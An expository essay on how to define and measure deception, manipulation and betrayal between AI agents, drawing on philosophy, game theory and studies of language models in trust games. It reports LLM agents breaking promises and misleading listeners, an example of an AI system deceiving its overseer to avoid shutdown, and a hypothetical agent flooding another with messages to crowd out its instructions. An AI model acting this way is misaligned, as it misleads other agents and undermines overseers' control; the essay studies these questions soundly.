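# Betrayal, deception and manipulation between artificial agents: how to tell them apart and measure them in games

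## Trust, promises and games

Deception, manipulation and betrayal are three ways one agent can wrong another. Philosophers have mostly discussed them between people, but the same questions now arise between artificial agents, which are computer programs that exchange messages and act on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's principal). Most such agents today run on large language models, which produce text in reply to text. Researchers have begun to put these agents in simple games to see how often one misleads another or breaks a promise.

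Suppose agent A looks after ten dollars' worth of computing credit for one firm, and agent B, which works for another firm, could put the credit to better use. B writes to A that if A transfers the credit, B will send back half of whatever it makes. A transfers the credit, and B turns it into thirty dollars but sends nothing back.

A's principal might say that B lied, that it manipulated A, or that it betrayed A. These are different charges and need different evidence. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. B therefore lied if it already planned to keep the money when it sent its message, but not if it meant to share and changed its mind an hour later. Manipulation depends on whether B influenced A's choice by improper means that bypassed or exploited A's reasoning, for instance by flooding A with messages that B knew would crowd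 out A's instructions. B could do this using only true statements, and could still send A half the money afterwards. Betrayal requires that A trusted B to send the half and that B failed to send it. If A passed the credit as a plain gamble, or because its programmers had told it to pass everything on, B broke its promise but did not betray A, because A had not trusted it.

### Trust and mere reliance

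People rely on many things they do not trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier described a shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to shop keep buying there, and they may count on the new security guards to scare off poisoners, but they have lost their trust. On Baier's account, they now rely on other people's fear instead of their good will. She defined trust, to a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

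Baier also marked the difference by how a failure affects the person relying on someone. Those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have let them down. In 1994 Richard Holton turned this remark into a test, on which trusting someone to do something means relying on them and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they come through. The owner of a broken alarm clock may be annoyed with it, but it would be a mistake to feel betrayed. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later writers have mostly kept "betrayed" and "disappointed" from Baier's phrase and dropped "let down". That middle category is worth keeping because an agent can fail another in a way that is more than bad luck but less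 than betrayal.

Most philosophers accept that trust is reliance plus some further condition, but they disagree about what that condition is. Carolyn McLeod's *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the main positions. Some writers add no condition and hold that to trust someone is to judge the risk of relying on them to be low. Critics reply that this erases the distinction between trust and reliance. Baier's condition is reliance on the other person's good will, but a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Holton's condition, a readiness to feel betrayed, may not cover every case. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car half expecting the teenager to abuse the favour, in the hope that being trusted will teach responsibility, and it is doubtful that a failure would betray them. Katherine Hawley's view, as reported in the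 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, requires a commitment by the person trusted, whatever their motives. A colleague who always brings too much lunch has made no commitment to feed anybody, so on this view relying on that colleague for leftovers is not trust.

These accounts share a core idea that is enough to work with. To trust an agent is to rely on it to do something and also to expect this *of* the agent, so that failure would be more than bad luck. Someone who puts books on a shelf expects *that* it will bear their weight, but doesn't hold the shelf responsible if it breaks. Hawley's version is practical for studying software because message logs can record commitments but not good will. This doesn't make it the right account of trust, and it leaves open whether a program can expect anything of another agent in the required sense.

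### What a promise adds

The simplest kind of commitment is a promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), promissory obligations are unusual in two ways. The promiser owes them only to the promisee, whereas we owe the duty not to harm to everyone. The promiser also seems to create them just by choosing to, which David Hume compared to transubstantiation.

A promise is more than a sincere forecast of one's own behaviour. In *Betraying Trust*, Collin O'Neil (2017) imagines Andy, who wants to attend a conference but whose laboratory mice will die if nobody feeds them. Sara tells him that she plans to come in and feed them, that she reserves the right to change her mind, and that she is very unlikely to do so. Andy can reasonably rely on her. If something comes up, she can warn him in good time or find someone else to feed the mice without wronging him.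 Her statement gave her a duty to protect him from loss, whereas a promise would have obliged her to feed the mice.

One influential account, by T. M. Scanlon, derives this duty from expectations. Roughly, suppose Sara knows that Andy wants to be assured that she will feed the mice, and she deliberately leads him to expect it in order to assure him. If all of this is openly understood between them, she must feed the mice unless he releases her or she has some special justification. This account has difficulty with promises that nobody believes. Scanlon himself discussed a friend who has broken so many promises that his next one raises no expectation. Most people would say that the promise still binds him, so an account based on expectation needs another explanation for why it does.

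O'Neil concludes that Sara's promise would bind her even if Andy did not trust her and she knew it. Trust can also exist where no one has promised anything, as when a traveller falls asleep on a train among strangers. So evidence that B broke a promise does not settle whether B betrayed A's trust, or vice versa.

### Games and cheap talk

Economists use the word *game* for any situation in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. The parties, called *players*, each choose from a set of *actions*. Each combination of actions gives every player a *payoff*, a number that measures how well that player does. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

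An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than they could have been. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models six games in *When Agents Lie*. In one of them, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners have agreed to split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives its eater 10 in enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. If all five order the cheap dish, each ends up with 5 − 2 = 3. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra 6, or 1.2, so they end up 3.8 better off whatever the others order. Every diner therefore has reason to order the expensive dish, but if they all do, each ends up with 10 − 8 = 2 instead of 3.

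Players may be allowed to talk before they act. *Cheap talk* is talk that is free to send and binds nobody. According to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), the messages do not directly affect payoffs, but they can connect one player's decision to what another player knows. A diner who announces "cheap" and then orders the steak faces no penalty for the announcement. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, disagreed with two assumptions economists have sometimes made, that such talk generally leads players to good outcomes and that nobody should ever believe it.

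### The trust game

The exchange between A and B at the start is itself a game. A has 10 and can either keep the money, which ends the game, or pass it to B, in which case it becomes 30. B then either splits the 30 equally with A or keeps it all.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A passes, B shares | 15 | 15 |
| A passes, B keeps everything | 0 | 30 |

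If both players care only about their own payoff, B will keep everything once it has the money, because it prefers 30 to 15. A foresees this and never passes. Both finish worse off than if A had passed and B had shared.

In practice, A is rarely certain what B will do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will share. If A passes, it gets 15 if B shares and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 15*p*. Keeping the money guarantees 10, so passing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If *p* is 0.4, passing has an expected payoff of 6 and A should keep its money. Now suppose B promises to share, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but raises A's estimate to 0.8. The expected payoff from passing is now 12, so A passes.

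It is less obvious whether A should raise its estimate that B will share from 0.4 to 0.8 after hearing B promise to do so. A B that intends to keep everything has good reason to make the same promise as a B that intends to share. If both kinds always make it, A learns nothing from hearing it and should leave the estimate at 0.4. Two beliefs could justify raising it to 0.8. A might think that sharers are more likely than keepers to promise, but they would have to be six times as likely, because the odds of sharing must rise from 2 to 3 up to 4 to 1. Or A might think that promising changes what B does, in which case two thirds of the Bs that would otherwise have kept the money must honour the promise once they have made it. The second belief depends on promises creating an obligation, and a B that breaks its promise exploits A's belief in that obligation.

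Communication does seem to change how artificial agents play. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents that could send one another free public messages went to war less often overall, even though nearly half of the messages from one model, GPT-5, contained open language about dominance or striking first. The lower average rate of conflict does not show that any given message deserved to be believed.

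The game is a simplified version of one from Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). In the original, the first player could send any part of ten dollars, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player could return any amount. The design excluded reputation, contracts and threats of punishment as reasons for sending money, so self-interested players should have sent nothing. According to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021), 30 of the 32 first players sent something, and the average was $5.16. The all-or-nothing version can't show partial trust, which a sliding amount can, but it shows clearly whether B shared.

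Researchers like the game because, according to *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), it captures trust as voluntarily taking a risk based on beliefs about the other player. This is close to the thinnest of the philosophers' accounts, which treats trust as only a judgement that the risk is low. The two-thirds threshold also assumes that A cares only about its own expected payoff. Passing does not prove that A trusts B, since an A instructed to maximise the joint total would always pass (30 is more than 10), whatever it thought of B.

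### How a language model plays

Language models take in and produce text, so experimenters describe the game in a *prompt* containing the rules, the model's role and the permitted actions. A program then extracts the chosen action from the reply and calculates the payoffs. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) are very short. In one, the model is an investor with $100, any money it places with a banker will triple, and it must answer with a single number in square brackets. In the other, the model is the banker and has received $50, which has tripled to $150, and it must state how much to return. Neither prompt requires a second player. For its repeated games, *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) pairs a model in the first role with scripted partners whose responses follow fixed types.

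Experimenters can also ask the model how much it expects to get back, which measures trust more closely than the transfer alone. *Social Priors* (2026) recorded both for prosocial and antisocial versions of models, and the two measures did not change together. The prosocial versions expected more money back from every kind of partner, including AI agents, but the difference in how much the two versions sent was smaller when the partner was an AI agent. In another variation, a random device made the partner's decision while the displayed amounts stayed the same. One can bet on a random device but hardly trust it, so this comparison is directly relevant to distinguishing trust from mere reliance.

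Studying promises requires a longer procedure. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, each agent first writes a private plan, stating what it intends to do and what it will say publicly. It then makes its public announcement after seeing any earlier ones. Next, it sees all the announcements and its own plan, and privately chooses an action. After the round, it learns what everyone did and gives each other player a trust score from 1 to 5, which the program feeds into its next plan. The prompts also include an instruction to maximise its own outcome, which may partly explain why it breaks promises.

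It is debatable whether an announcement made under these rules is a promise. The prompt describes it as a statement of *intended* action, and it is common knowledge that the real choice comes after all the announcements, so it is closer to Sara's plan, with its right to change her mind, than to a binding commitment. The case for calling it a promise is even weaker in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), because the models did not choose their announcements. The experimenters assigned them so that every model would face the same temptations.

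If an agent's private plan reads "expensive" and its announcement reads "cheap", the mismatch is evidence that the agent lied, but not proof. The plan is more text from the same model, written because a prompt asked for it, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may not reflect the computation that produced the action. They therefore treat its contents as self-reported premeditation, which is weaker than verified intent.

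## How to tell whether one agent deceived another

In the exchange over computing credit, B wrote that it would send back half of what it made, and then sent nothing. Whether B deceived A depends on the answers to four questions. Did A come to hold a false belief? Did B cause it? Did B itself think the belief was false? And did B intend A to hold it? The payment records show that B did not do what it said it would, but they aren't enough to answer these questions. Researchers disagree about how many of the answers must be yes for something to count as deception, and about what would count as a yes when the agents are programs.

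### Lying and deceiving

No definition of lying is universally accepted. According to James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), the most widely accepted definition is the one used so far, under which a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. Deceiving someone, on the traditional definition, means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

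A lie doesn't always deceive. If Sophie got homework today but tells Nicole she didn't, and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has lied but has not deceived Nicole. A lie can also fail to deceive a hearer who believes it, if what the liar said turns out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking this is false. The comrade happens to be there, so the belief the interrogators form is true.

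An agent can also deceive without lying. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with Valentino last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, Mary has deceived him with a true statement, which philosophers call a *palter*. A study that measures deception by counting false statements will include Sophie's failed lie and miss Mary's palter.

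The traditional definition of lying is awkward for artificial agents because the liar must address someone they take to be a person. Mahon's examples of things one cannot lie to include goldfish, dogs and robots. Some philosophers reject this restriction, and anyone who says that one program lied to another has to reject it too. Deception has no such restriction, since one can deceive anything that is capable of having beliefs. (Whether deception is also a kind of manipulation is a separate dispute.)

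Philosophers have proposed several changes to the definition of deceiving. Suppose Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and the bridge is in fact unsafe. On Thomas Carson's version, this is deception because Michael doesn't believe the bridge is safe, even though he doesn't believe it's unsafe either. Other versions include preventing someone from giving up a false belief. The broadest include hiding the truth, although Mahon argues that leaving someone ignorant is different from making them mistaken.

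Mahon also requires the deceiver to produce evidence for the belief. Someone who makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain has not deceived him, and by the same reasoning an agent that rewrote another agent's parameters would have tampered with it but not deceived it. The evidence must also cause the belief. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, describes an estate agent who dresses like an expert. If the customer thinks he is an expert only because a friend said so, the estate agent has not deceived the customer by dressing that way.

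Heidenreich checked logicians' definitions against the philosophers' conditions and found that only a few met them all. One of these was a 2010 definition of lying by Sakama and colleagues, which has three parts: agent *i* communicates *p* to agent *j*, *i* believes that *p* is false, and *i* intends *j* to believe *p*. The definition is precise, but it takes beliefs and intentions as given, so anyone applying it to a trained program must first say what it means for the program to believe or intend something.

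### Reading belief and intention from behaviour

One way to do this is to define both by what an agent does and what it would have done if things had been different, as *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) does. A *structural causal game* is a diagram with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows that show which of them affect which. Separate arrows show what each agent can observe when it decides. Each agent has a *policy*, a rule that turns its observations into a decision. One can change a single thing in the game, such as what an agent observes, and work out what follows.

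Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, then a target sees this move and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 if it makes the move it prefers, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak.

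| Signaller's payoff | Target holds back | Target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller would prefer to retreat, but retreating provokes an attack and yields a payoff of 1, while defending yields 2. Weak and strong signallers both defend, so the target learns nothing from seeing a defence. It doesn't attack because nine in ten signallers are strong.

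To find out whether a weak signaller deceives the target by defending, Ward and colleagues first establish what the target believes. On their definition, an agent believes something if it acts as though it knew it to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. If an extra arrow in the diagram let the target observe whether the signaller was strong, the target would attack weak signallers and spare strong ones. In the actual game it spares the signaller, as it would if it knew that the signaller was strong. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, which is false when the signaller is weak.

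They similarly define an agent as intending to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently if the effect had been guaranteed whatever it did. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 instead of defending and getting 2. It defends only to prevent an attack, so it intends to influence the target's decision.

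Under the full definition, the signaller deceives the target about a proposition if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the signaller does not believe it. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on the proposition "I am strong", which means it does not believe the proposition. A weak signaller that defends therefore deceives the target.

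The definition excludes two kinds of accident. In one example, a submarine honestly tells another where a minefield is, but noise corrupts the message. The sender wanted to influence where the other submarine went, but not to give it a false belief. In the other, a tennis umpire who sees correctly 99% of the time calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire wants the player to believe the call, but also believes it.

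Belief in this sense is all or nothing. The target should think there is a one in ten chance that the signaller is weak. That estimate is sensible and hardly a false belief, but the target counts as believing that the signaller is strong because it acts as if it were certain. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

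More strangely, their test of what the speaker believes implies that an agent can deceive by repeating what it was told. Imagine a sales agent whose principal has wrongly told it that a product is safe, and which would have called the product safe whatever its principal had said. Because its behaviour does not depend on whether the product is safe, it does not count as believing the product is safe. If it calls the product safe to get a sale, and the buyer believes it, it has deceived the buyer. This may be the right verdict, since the agent cares no more about the truth than Michael does about the bridge. But the verdict depends on what the agent would have said if its principal had told it something else, which never happened.

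Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, turned the definition into a program. It compares an agent's policy with a reference policy known to be honest, checks every possible setting of the game, and reports deception if any setting meets the definition's conditions. They used it during training to block deceptive policies in two small games, and in both the agent learned the best honest policy. They warn that checking every setting may be intractable in larger games, and a conversation between language models has far more settings than either game.

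For a system that is still learning, an experimenter can test what it would have done by retraining it in a game where its messages have no effect. With a finished language model, the experimenter can change only the prompt. In the credit example, the experimenter could tell B that A's transfer is automatic. If B then stops promising to send back half, it probably made the promise to get the transfer. But B might have promised for this reason even if it really meant to share, so the test shows what B was trying to achieve, not whether it was sincere.

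### What the listener loses

It is also possible to ignore the speaker's beliefs and intentions and ask whether the listener would have been better off without the conversation. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception this way and call the quantity *regret*:

Regret = Σ E[*r*(*s*, *a*ₜ) when acting on *b*₀] − Σ E[*r*(*s*, *a*ₜ) when acting on *b*ₜ]

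Here *s* is the true state of the world, *a*ₜ is the listener's action at step *t*, and *r* is the reward it gets. E means the expected value, and Σ adds up the steps. In the first sum the listener acts on *b*₀, its belief before the speaker said anything. In the second it acts on *b*ₜ, its belief after hearing the speaker. Positive regret means that the speaker was deceptive, negative regret that it was altruistic, and zero that it was neutral. (The published equation has the two sums in the opposite order, but the accompanying text makes clear that positive regret means deception.)

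Without B's promise, A would have kept its 10. After the promise, A passed the money on and got nothing. A's regret is therefore 10 − 0 = 10, and B was deceptive. If B had shared, A would have received 15, its regret would have been −5, and B would have been altruistic. However, A's regret is 10 whether B planned to keep the money all along, changed its mind an hour later, or tried to pay but was blocked by a software fault.

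The result also depends on what counts as a reward. A lie that makes the listener richer has negative regret if only money counts, but it can have positive regret if accurate beliefs count too. Abdulhai and colleagues tried both versions, which they call task regret and belief regret, and a combination. They asked 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was, from 1 to 5, in 1,500 interactions across three scenarios: a house sale, a consultation with a nutritionist, and small talk between colleagues. They also asked three language models of the time for ratings. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It includes only the best of the three models, GPT-4.

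| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret did better than task regret in all three scenarios, so people seem to have cared more about whether the speaker misinformed the listener than about how much this hurt the listener. The fit is good for the house sale, but for the nutritionist even the combined measure explains only about 14% of the variation in ratings (0.37 squared). The combined measure had an advantage over the language models because it came from a regression, presumably on these ratings. GPT-4 is old by now, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would judge deception.

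Some of the same researchers later moved away from regret. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that a version of regret based only on how far the listener's beliefs move cannot distinguish a seller who corrects a buyer's mistake from one who creates it. They propose *belief misalignment*, which measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after the speaker has spoken, and report that it matched human judgements better than the other measures they tried.

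They also report that eight language models behaved deceptively in about 26% of their turns when given ordinary goals, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. The study covers unintended deception as well, so this is not a rate of lying. Misalignment alone also doesn't show that the speaker caused the false belief. For example, a buyer who wrongly thinks the house has a garage will still think so after an honest seller has talked only about the kitchen.

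### What else the speaker could have said

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel separates three properties of messages that people tend to group together as "dishonest". In his model, a sender who knows the state of the world sends a message to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. A message is a *lie* if it has an accepted meaning that the sender believes to be false. It is *deceptive* if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. It is *damaging* if another available message would have led the receiver to a better outcome. The tests for deception and damage compare the message with others the sender could have sent, not with what the receiver believed beforehand.

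"Closer to the truth" has an exact meaning here. A message *m* is deceptive if there is another message *n* such that

belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × *ρ*

where *p* is less than 1 and *ρ* is a belief that gives the true state no chance at all. The belief after *n* must give the true state at least some chance.

Suppose there are two equally likely states, 0 and 1. When the state is 1, the sender always says "1", and when it is 0, the sender says "1" half the time. A receiver who knows this and hears "1" should give state 1 a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. If the state is 0, the message is a lie. It is also deceptive, because it leads the receiver to give the true state a probability of one third, whereas "0" would have made the receiver certain of it (so *p* is one third). Two thirds is the correct estimate given what the receiver heard, so on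 Sobel's definition even a fully rational receiver who knows the sender's strategy can be deceived.

Under this definition, lies do not always deceive. If sellers exaggerate and buyers discount their claims by exactly the right amount, the buyers end up with accurate beliefs. Conversely, a poker player who bets heavily on a poor hand can deceive the others without saying a word. The online post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes an imaginary predator that copies the mating signal of its prey. It asks whether the signal still deceives the prey once they have learned that it is equally likely to come from a predator or a mate. Sobel's answer would depend on whether the predator could have done something else that revealed it was a predator.

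Sobel considered using the receiver's prior belief as the baseline, as the regret measure does, but rejected it. Telling part of the truth usually improves on the prior belief, so it usually isn't deceptive under that baseline, whereas Sobel counts it as deceptive if the sender could have revealed everything. By this strict standard, an agent that keeps its principal's maximum price confidential in a negotiation would be deceptive if it could have stated the price and been believed. It would not be deceptive under Mahon's distinction between ignorance and error, because it only leaves the other side ignorant of the price.

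The choice of baseline also matters in the war game. When a weak signaller defends, the target still thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the signaller is strong. It holds back, as it would have done anyway, so its regret is zero. But if the signaller had retreated, the target would have taken it to be weak, so defending is deceptive on Sobel's definition.

| Definition | What has to happen to the listener | What it assumes about the speaker | A weak signaller that defends |
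|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal games | It acts as if certain of something false | It acts to influence the listener's decision and doesn't believe the falsehood | Deceptive |
| Regret | It does worse than it would have on its prior belief | Nothing about belief or intention | Neutral |
| Sobel's | Another message would have left its beliefs closer to the truth | It knows the state and can predict how the listener will interpret messages | Deceptive |

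Sobel describes deception informally as deliberate, but his formal definition has no condition about intention. It does assume that the sender has a model of how the receiver interprets messages. A learning system may have no such model and may repeat a message only because that message earned a reward in training. An observer who knows the receiver's beliefs can still apply Sobel's definition, but the result describes the message's effect, not the agent's reasons for sending it.

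Sobel distinguishes deception from damage. A doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis may deceive a patient without harming them. If the patient's comfort is the only reward, the doctor would count as altruistic under the regret measure.

### The dispute over intention

Some philosophers think that people can deceive without intending to. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. Or suppose she has the date wrong and tells him that there is no talk on Friday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some writers would say Steffi deceived Paul in both cases. Many others would say she only misled him, because they use "deceive" only for intentional acts.

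In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue for the broader use. They start from the deceived party, who can acquire a false belief whether or not anybody intended it, and cite human and animal examples. A robot's appearance and behaviour can lead people to overestimate its abilities or think it has feelings, and then trust it with the care of vulnerable people. (John Danaher's "hidden state deception" is the reverse case, in which a robot conceals an ability it has.) They consider such deception wrong when it harms individuals or society, even if nobody set out to benefit from it.

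The usual objection is that if causing a false belief is enough for deception, honest error counts too. Steffi would deceive Paul by getting the date wrong, the submarine would deceive its ally when noise corrupts its signal, and a white object would deceive us by looking red under a coloured light. The objection is persuasive if the question is whether one agent wronged another. It is weaker against Sharkey and Sharkey, who want to prevent harm, because a person who relies on a robot that can't help them is in danger whatever its makers intended. Whether an agent misleads others by mistake or for gain also affects what will stop it. Correcting its information should stop the mistakes, but gives an agent that misleads for gain no reason to stop.

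Some definitions are meant to exclude honest error without mentioning intention. *AI Deception* (2025) requires that a signal systematically produce false beliefs and that these change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. Steffi's mistake about the date is a single error and gains her nothing, so it doesn't count as deception. But a sales agent with a faulty catalogue could meet the definition if the errors all happened to make its products look better.

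*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) also does without beliefs and intentions, but it defines an *incentive* to deceive. In its example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with its human overseer or not. The system gains 1 point for acting according to its type (helping humans if aligned, not helping if unaligned) and loses 1 for doing the opposite. It also gains 10 if the overseer leaves it running and loses 10 if the overseer shuts it down. In one equilibrium, the system always helps and the overseer never shuts it down. The system has an incentive to deceive because its behaviour influences the overseer's decision, would have no influence if the overseer could see its type, and leads the overseer to a different decision than they would make if they could see it. This definition also covers deception as a side effect of pursuing another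 goal. The following year, the same three researchers required belief and intention in their definition.

Other definitions have included intention from the start. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, defines deception as an intentional process and requires the deceiver to have an ulterior goal. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false, and it measures intention and behaviour separately.

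*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sensibly suggests using behavioural definitions of deception to classify risks, since a system can do harm without any intentionally deceptive mechanism, as old poker-playing computers did to gamblers. These definitions are too coarse to explain why a model chose the behaviour. Finding that B's messages regularly leave other agents with false beliefs can therefore justify restricting B, but it doesn't establish that B meant to deceive them.

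It is difficult to establish that a language model meant to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model appears to believe is easily changed by context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This complicates the test of telling B that A's transfer is automatic. If B stops promising to share, it may have lost its reason to promise, or it may be playing a different role. Repeating the test with many wordings would help separate these explanations. Without such evidence, an investigator can reasonably conclude that B misled A, but not that B meant to.

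## How to tell whether one agent manipulated another

B could have obtained A's credit without misleading A, by sending it so many accurate messages that A lost track of its principal's instruction never to transfer credit without approval. A's principal could still reasonably call this manipulation.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers good reasons, and with coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative when it is neither of these.

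### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons but still wants to change her mind. He might exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to sulk. People commonly call all of these manipulation. Noggle groups explanations of what they have in common under three headings: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

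Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would bypass reason, because it would make people buy a drink without considering whether they wanted it. None of Irving's tactics bypasses reason so completely. Tonya, for example, still thinks about his request each time he nags her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend a weaker version of the test, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. This definition covers a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that fewer patients would agree if told it had a 10% death rate. It leaves out nagging, since a teenager who nags for a phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include nagging, but also graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.

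Some recent accounts hold that manipulation makes reasoning worse instead of bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. Applying this to an artificial agent requires deciding which reasons count. They might be its instructions or its principal's real interests, and these can conflict.

The trickery test comes from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). It defines manipulating someone as trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something unimportant. By this test, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, and B manipulated A by drawing A's attention away from the instruction that mattered. *Interpersonal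 Manipulation* describes this as the most influential account, but the test has trouble counting emotional blackmail as manipulation. If Irving sincerely threatens to end the friendship unless Tonya gives in, she is right to believe him and to be upset.

Pressure explains that case better. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would have been awkward but possible, so she did not coerce the patient. But Iago puts no pressure on Othello when he plants the handkerchief, so pressure can't explain his manipulation. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

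Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why the two belong together. Noggle has since proposed that both induce mistakes, trickery by producing a faulty state of mind and pressure by making people act against their better judgement. Others doubt that any definition will cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it matters more to identify the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable. This is good advice for anyone reading message logs, because others can check a claim such as "B repeated its request until A gave in" even if they define manipulation differently.

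An agent can also get its way by changing the target's situation. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a hospital bed pretends to be suicidal, and a police officer believes him and takes him to a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. He tricked the officer and exploited the rules that bound the psychiatrist. This distinction matters for programs because they often follow fixed rules. If A must release credit whenever a request carries a certain label, and B gets that label attached to a request, B has exploited A's rules without affecting A's judgement.

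### What an investigator would have to know

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked how to recognise manipulation by systems whose designers never intended it. They identified incentive, intent, covertness and harm as the four factors on which definitions of manipulation depend. They focused mainly on human targets, but the same factors apply when the target is a program.

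A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. In a causal diagram, this appears as a path from the system's actions, through the other party, to its reward. For example, the posts a recommender shows today can change what users like, which affects how much they click tomorrow. Finding such paths requires knowledge of the whole training process, not just the reward, because a language model may have learned to manipulate by imitating people in novels or on the internet. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since the system may never have learned to act on it.

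Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One definition of intent they discuss, by Hal Ashton, has four conditions: the system had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to establish because people cannot easily read how a language model represents the world, but an experimenter can instead change how the system's actions affect the target and see whether the system adapts. Suppose agent B sends agent A long messages that crowd out A's instructions, and A's developers then prevent this. If B switches to another tactic that does distract A, it was probably trying to distract A all along. A definition of manipulation that did not require intent would include a system that tried a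 harmful tactic once while exploring at random.

Covertness is the degree to which the target is unaware of how the system is trying to change it. An investigator must therefore find out what the target understood. Asking is unreliable, because people may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say that the system influenced them. It's also unclear what the target must be unaware of: how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it exists at all. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably does require covertness. On their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This would make ordinary nagging a form of coercion, which is implausible. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which draws on the same framework, treats covertness as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation.

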